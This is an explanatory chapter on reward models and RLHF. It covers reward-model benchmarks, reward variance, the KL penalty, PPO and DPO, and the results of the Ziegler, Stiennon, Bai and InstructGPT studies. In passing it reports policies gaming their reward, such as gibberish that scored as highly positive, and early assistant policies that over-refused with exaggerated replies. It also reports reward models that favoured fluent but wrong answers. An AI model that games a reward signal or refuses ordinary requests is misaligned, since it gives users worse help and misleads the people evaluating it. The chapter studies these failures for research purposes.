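Developers test a reward model on comparisons that were not used to train it, and public benchmarks let them compare models from different teams. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In most of the test, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and passes if the good one gets the highest score, so guessing would pass 25% of the time.

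The six subjects are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. A program checked which answers followed precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". The ties section contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and keep the gaps among the correct ones small. If it scored "red" well above the other correct colours, reinforcement learning could teach the policy to always say "red".

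The top model in their results was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) also lists it at 84.1%, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database has results for 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

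Preferences are subjective, so Malik and colleagues chose questions where one answer is demonstrably better. Newer benchmarks test other abilities, and the same Skywork model does much worse on some of them.

| Benchmark | What the model must recognise | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | The one good answer among four | 84.1% | 25% |
| RM-Bench | The correct answer, whatever its style | 92.8% | 50% |
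| RMGAP, pairs | The style that the prompt calls for | 68.0% | 50% |
| RMGAP, best of four | The style that the prompt calls for | 46.6% | 25% |
| DeepResearch RewardBench, pairs | The better of two research reports | 68.1% | 50% |

Reward models have clearly improved on RM-Bench. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is presented more impressively than the right one. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got only 42.1% of these right, worse than guessing, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A version of the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, got 93.5%. Some recent comparisons leave these models out. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generative reward model, which writes an assessment before its verdict, has the best average on RM-Bench and the first RewardBench.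 That model scores 75.7% on RM-Bench, well below the newer Skywork model, which is missing from the paper's table.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on differing preferences. Zhou and Li generated four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in only 70% of pairs and picked the right answer out of four 49% of the time. Since each prompt describes what the user wants, many of the models' errors can't be blamed on missing information about the user.

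Research reports are also difficult to score, because they are usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long and contain specialist knowledge and many citations. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that no scalar reward model exceeded 68.1% accuracy on pairs of such reports, while GPT-4.1 acting as a judge reached 91.9%. The comparison may favour language-model judges, because other language models produced the original ratings using detailed criteria. PhD holders and PhD students then removed cases where they completely disagreed.

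Larger scalar reward models are only modestly more accurate. Malik and colleagues' own best models scored 72.8% with 8 billion parameters and 76.1% with 70 billion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also reports that scalar models improved only marginally up to 70 billion parameters, whereas generative reward models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Ouyang's choice of a small reward model therefore probably reduced accuracy only slightly.

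### When an accurate reward model teaches poorly

A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers they chose.

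The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the results on nine tasks, where the starting policy averaged 54.1. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% mostly raised the average to around 60. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

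Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy usually writes one of four summaries. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and another 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the summaries correctly and would pick the same one in best-of-N sampling. But training strengthens an answer according to how far its score exceeds the average, so the policy learns almost nothing from the second reward model.

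The team measured these gaps by the variance of scores across the answers a policy is likely to write. They proved that when this variance is low, the reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. In theory, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it gives a very high score to one good answer.

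They then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model instead of human judgement as the true standard. They trained five ordinary reward models to imitate it and built a sixth that ranked every answer perfectly but gave them scores that were close together. After the team put all the rewards on a common scale, the perfect ranker had a variance of 0.11, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models with variances of up to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imitations worked better than training with the true standard. With longer training, policies that learned from imitations stopped improving sooner, as measured by the true standard, and sometimes got worse, so accuracy still mattered.

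Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The model that scored highest on the first RewardBench, at 90.9%, did not always produce the best policy. The model that scored lowest, at 65.4%, had the largest variance, and training with it most increased the reward it assigned, but did not produce the best answers.

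Benchmarks can also mislead because they test reward models on answers from models other than the policy. Among the five imitations, the one trained entirely on the policy's own answers was right about those answers 66% of the time and about other models' answers 63% of the time. The one trained entirely on other models' answers scored 59% on the policy's answers and 76% on other models' answers. A standard benchmark would rank the second higher, although the first is more accurate on the policy's answers, which are what a reward model has to score during training.

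Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

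## Training the language model against the reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy on prompts alone, without further labels. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 prompts from customers and had the policy write 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt. They worked through 500 batches of 512 answers and repeated the same steps for each batch:

1. Pick a set of prompts at random.
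2. Have the policy write an answer to each one, drawing every token at random according to the policy's own probabilities.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model.
4. Subtract a penalty that grows as the answer becomes more probable under the policy than under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.
5. Adjust the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), so that answers with a high remaining reward become more likely.

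### The KL penalty

The reward that the policy learns from is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 1.7, and the policy is three times as likely to write it as the reference model. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value that Ouyang's team used, the penalty is $0.02 \times \log 3 = 0.02$, which leaves 1.68. If the answer has become less likely, the logarithm is negative and the reward goes up slightly.

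Averaged over the policy's own answers, this logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training therefore aims for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Ziegler and colleagues, in their experiments on style, aimed for a divergence of 10 nats when training for a positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description. At 10 nats, a typical answer is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The answers were 24 tokens long, so each token is on average about 1.5 times as probable.

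Software usually calculates the penalty for each token separately. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the rewards for one summary, in which the last token receives the reward model's score of 4.50 and every other token receives only its own penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many answers instead of always writing the same one. It keeps the policy close to text where the reward model's scores are valid, although this does not rule out over-optimisation. In the style experiments it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

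The penalty keeps the text readable by comparing the policy with a model of ordinary English. The team also trained a policy without it. The reward came from a classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews, and the policy had to continue passages from novels. In every published sample, it continued the passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a plain entropy bonus made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

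Choosing $\beta$ takes some trial and error. Ouyang's labellers gave the best ratings to policies trained with values of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones at both 0 and 2. Ziegler's team found that two runs with the same $\beta$ could drift by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

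$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this at 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. At 9 nats, it lowers $\beta$ by 1%. These small steps prevent one unusual batch from changing the penalty abruptly.

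### The best possible policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective for a given prompt as

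$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy has no effect on $\beta \log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

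Suppose the reference model writes a vague summary of the landlord's letter 90% of the time and a precise one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the precise summary gets a weight of $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$ and the vague one gets 0.9, so the precise summary has 23% of the total weight.

| $\beta$ | Share of precise summaries | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
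| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

$\beta$ also affects what happens when people disagree. In the earlier example, readers split 60 to 40 between the summary that gave the exact rent and the one that mentioned the boiler, and the first scored 0.41 higher. If the reference model writes both summaries equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes them in the ratio 60 to 40, matching the readers' split. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the exact rent 98% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.02$ it almost never mentions the boiler.

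Training may stop well short of this optimum. With the review classifier as the reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many answers from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training answers, their policies had clearly lower reward than the optimal policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap, so how far a policy moves from the reference model depends on the length of training as well as $\beta$.

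### How PPO updates the policy

Developers can't compute the optimal policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. PPO instead moves the model towards that policy in small steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

PPO raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. A reward of 1.7 is better than expected if answers to that prompt usually earn 1, and worse than expected if they usually earn 2. A separate network, the value function, provides the expectation by predicting the final reward from the text written so far. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model and trained it alongside the policy.

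The value function also helps identify which tokens deserve credit or blame. Suppose the policy writes "the rent goes up in June" although the letter says May. The value function might predict a reward of 0.8 after "the rent goes up in" and only 0.2 after "June". That drop of 0.6 counts against "June". It counts less against earlier words because PPO's usual advantage estimate gives less weight to changes that come later.

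Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and further updates can push it much too far. PPO limits this by clipping. For each token, it calculates the ratio $\rho$ between the current probability and the probability when the policy wrote the answer. With advantage $A$, it maximises

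$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually about 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, training gains nothing by raising it above 12%. If the advantage is negative, training gains nothing by lowering the probability below 8%. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way, for example by making a good token less likely. In that case the formula uses the unclipped value, and training can still correct the mistake.

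Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, largely because training failed badly on one task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

That penalty measured the change since the latest batch, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures the total change since reinforcement learning began. Clipping can't replace the RLHF penalty, because the clipping limit resets with every batch. For example, a token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as likely.

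PPO therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes a later move towards simpler algorithms that save memory by leaving out the value function. One of these is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt.

### Mixing in pretraining text

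Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made the policy worse at some tasks that were not the target of the training. They reduced the damage with a variant called PPO-ptx, which adds ordinary next-token training on the text used to pretrain GPT-3, the model they started from:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\,[\,\log \pi(x)\,]$$

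They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated. The results below are for models with 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
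| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On the three tests where PPO had lowered scores the most, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on the other two. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO. It recovered less when the prompts contained no solved examples, and on DROP it then scored 15.2 compared with GPT-3's 27.5. The SFT model scored only 15.8 on the same test, so reinforcement learning was probably not the only cause of the gap.

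A larger KL penalty also holds the policy close to an earlier model, but it did not give the same protection as training on pretraining text. The team tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, 100 times the usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty is calculated only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. Those prompts were mostly customer requests, so the policy could get much worse at a task like translation while the penalty stayed small. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material, and the model trains on it directly.

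The extra text doubled the training time. With half as much, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With four times as much, early results suggested better ratings from labellers, but training took several times as long.

### When to collect comparisons

As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Developers can collect every comparison before reinforcement learning starts or keep collecting while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues call these offline and online collection.

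In their online runs, the team sent the policy's latest answers to labellers and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. They scheduled most of the labelling early, so that halfway through a run they had collected three quarters of the comparisons planned for the training period.

The team then compared policies trained each way on the same number of comparisons. Three labellers voted on summaries of 1,024 articles or posts per task. The online policy's summary won 65% of the time for news articles and 64% for posts, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for posts. Online collection made no clear difference on the style tasks, where the online policy won 50% of the time for positive tone and 52% for vivid description.

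The advantage for summaries is less certain than the number of articles suggests, because results also varied by chance between training runs, and the team had no estimate of how much. In the same tests, a policy trained with 60,000 comparisons of online posts beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. More data is unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so chance differences between runs may be almost as large as the benefit of online collection.

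Even so, the team recommended collecting comparisons in batches as a compromise. Developers collect comparisons of the original model's answers, train a reward model on them and then train the policy while the reward model stays fixed. They then repeat the process with the new policy's answers. Online collection had weakened the quality checks. It had also tied labelling, reward model training and policy training into one system, where a bug in any part could stop everything and the researchers found it hard to improve one part at a time. Collecting in batches avoids these problems, and labellers still see what the policy has learned to do.

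In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, revising the procedure as the labels accumulated. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used comparisons of answers from supervised models, with some from PPO policies.

Retraining the reward model more often does not always help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the number of PPO updates before retraining, using another reward model in place of human judges. Waiting longer led to a higher final reward, perhaps because the value function is still inaccurate early in training.

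### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

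$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is impractical to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ then depends only on the policy and the reference model, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If $h(y)$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, the loss is

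$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \log h(y_w) - \beta \log h(y_l) \big) \big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's implied reward, $\beta \log h(y)$, in place of the score. At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The difference in implied reward is then $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, and the prediction rises to 53%. To predict 73%, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, the same shift that a reward difference of 1 produces in the optimal policy.

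Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. As in training a reward model, unexpected choices get more weight. A pair with equal implied rewards gets a weight of 0.5, while a pair whose preferred answer already leads by 3 gets a weight of 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the method can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum in theory, but limited data and imperfect training can make their results differ.

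In the DPO paper's experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of online posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the results depend on how well the researchers ran PPO. In a test on dialogue, they could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with no preference training, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead.

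DPO has no separate reward model, so developers can't test one before the policy starts learning, and they have no ready way to use prompts that lack comparisons. PPO can train on such prompts because its reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Standard DPO also trains offline, on a fixed set of answers. If the policy develops a bad habit that doesn't appear in those answers, no comparison will correct it.

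*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that offline DPO did significantly worse than an online version that trains on the current policy's answers, which performed about as well as GRPO. A semi-online version, which less frequently updates the model that writes the answers, came close to online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO loses some of the method's simplicity, though, because people, a reward model or a checking program must judge the new answers. In the experiments with retrained reward models, offline methods such as DPO did better than online methods when there were few comparisons, but worse when there were more.

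Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. Researchers took until the autumn to find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. Lambert compares the excitement about DPO in 2024 to that about reinforcement learning in 2025. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, describes DPO as a standard method that several popular language models use. Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, so it is unclear how many of the leading models of 2026 use it.

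## What the experiments found, from Ziegler et al. to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues first used human comparisons to change a model's writing style, which took only a few thousand comparisons. A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was given a short passage from a novel and generated the next 24 tokens. Labellers chose the happiest continuation in one experiment and the most vividly descriptive in another. They preferred the text of a policy trained with 5,000 comparisons to the untuned model's for 88% of passages in the happiness experiment and 86% in the description experiment. In one passage, three characters walk up to a counter at a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The untuned model had one of the visitors introduce herself and a friend. The trained policy made the constable friendlier: "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling".

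The untuned model was a weak baseline because it had not been directed to write happy text. The policy rewarded by a classifier of product reviews was a fairer baseline, since its reward also favoured positive writing. The policy trained on human choices still beat it 77% of the time. Policies trained with 5,000 comparisons won nearly half their contests against policies trained with 20,000, so the extra labels brought no visible gain.

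A bug accidentally showed how well the method worked. The researchers had told labellers never to choose sexually explicit text. During one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least while keeping its English fluent. It soon produced only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they didn't notice the problem until training had finished.

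### Summaries that copied whole sentences

The team trained summarization policies on two datasets, using up to 60,000 comparisons for each. One contained CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the sites' own highlights as reference summaries. The other contained Reddit posts, which often include a brief summary by the poster labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The table shows how often labellers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 comparisons.

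| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| A supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| A supervised model with the same reinforcement learning added | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people, but they liked the opening sentences of the source text even better. The policy also copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

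The fine-tuned model copied selectively. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The reward model may not have caused this, because the untuned model did not copy such openings either.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the policy copied because copying is an easy way to be accurate. The labellers' instructions penalised invented information but not copying. The untuned model already copied sometimes, and training made it copy more. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found the copying policy accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. The policy that began with supervised fine-tuning copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, but it was accurate in just 11 and 20 summaries. It paraphrased badly and often swapped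 people's names. Labellers who preferred the copying policy may therefore have been following their instructions.

Labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which a wish for accuracy does not easily explain. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, which is much quicker than judging whether it covers the main points. The quality checks did not catch this.

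Later evidence suggests that labellers had a better reason to prefer sentences copied from news articles, because some of the reference summaries were poor. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their own closely supervised labellers also rated the first three sentences of a news article above the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. Adjusting for length removed most of this gap. They examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the copied sentences won by at least three points. In 13 of these, the reference summary left out a key point, often because it was meant for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article.

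For Reddit posts, the suspicion that labellers checked hastily is harder to dismiss. The 2019 labellers preferred a post's first three sentences to the author's summary for 97% of posts, whereas simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labellers. But the two studies selected their posts and reference summaries differently, so closer supervision may not explain the whole change.

### Closer supervision of labellers in 2020

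Stiennon and colleagues tried to make labellers' judgements match their own. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes got immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For each comparison, labellers wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean before reading the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

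The researchers held office hours for labellers, discussed disagreements with them in video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour, so labellers earned nothing extra by rushing. To check whether standards were drifting, they included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a reference summary in most batches and tracked how often labellers chose each. The share stayed roughly constant. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

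The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger policy's summaries about 70% of the time, and gave 45% of them the top mark of 7, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

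Some of this advantage came from length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can cover more of the story. When the researchers adjusted statistically for length, the larger policy's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

The larger policy did not win by copying. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model. Better labelling may not be the reason, because the new policies started from supervised models, and the 2019 policy that started this way had already copied few whole sentences. The 2020 team also used larger models and changed the training algorithm, so the results do not show how much the extra work with labellers contributed.

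The reward model had learned something about meaning as well as style. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. When a person had edited a summary to improve it, the model chose the edited version almost as often as other people did. It was less reliable when the edit made the summary shorter. It then chose the improved version less than two thirds of the time, compared with 76% for people.

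The larger policy could also summarise news, although it was trained only on Reddit posts. Labellers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model and 5.4 for a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The policy's summaries were much shorter than the news model's. The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any of the three models.

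The study showed that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but it did not test RLHF against imitation of summaries that cost as much to collect as the labellers' comparisons. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. Labellers could have spent those hours writing good summaries, which would have given the supervised models better examples to imitate, but the researchers said this would have been too expensive to try.

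### A helpful and harmless assistant

Two teams extended the method from summaries to general requests in 2022. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to hold conversations (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In one version of the task, people asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

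The researchers gave labellers much more freedom than Stiennon and colleagues did. They let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement with the researchers. That agreement turned out to be low. Early on, about 20 labellers supplied roughly 80% of the data.

The team collected the helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 compared replies from a model trained without reinforcement learning. For the next 52,000, a reward model usually picked the best of 16 replies before the crowdworker saw it. The last 22,000 compared replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning. About once a week for five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the policy on the growing dataset and replaced the old policy with the new one.

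Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with this refreshed feedback, but those policies also had more data and better training settings. To control for this, the team trained two policies with the same settings, one on the original 44,000 comparisons and the other on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful. It is weaker evidence for the weekly schedule, because only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies and another third came from the best-of-16 replies.

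As the answers improved, people's choices between them became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they had collected the data. Refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid harm, and because crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request, such as explaining why it was dangerous. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests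 reduced the problem.

The researchers also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, and asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' replies with the models'. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply 56% of the time. The researchers warned against reading much into this, because many of the writers' questions were easy. Some of the model's replies also contained errors that most readers would not notice. For example, its plausible account of the origin of the word "gaol" had small mistakes that a reader could find only by looking the word up. The researchers concluded that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately".

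Crowdworkers could miss even simple errors. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. The reward model had a similar weakness. The researchers wrote a test in which a user asked how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher.

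On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse but generally improved its two largest ones when the prompt contained no solved examples. With solved examples, the large models did about as well as before. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, by contrast, scored lower on several tests after RLHF, and mixing in pretraining text did not fully reverse the drop. The two teams used different data, models and settings, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

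### InstructGPT

To train their InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 without labels for reinforcement learning. More than half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only 4% asked for summaries.

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers added examples of how to respond to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT won 71% of the time. InstructGPT also won about 73% of the time against the supervised model from the first step of its training. This comparison is a better measure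 of what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts the team had not used in training. Most were written for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might have favoured the new models, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%). OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT and adds results for the supervised model.

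| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| RealToxicity, a test for offensive text (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

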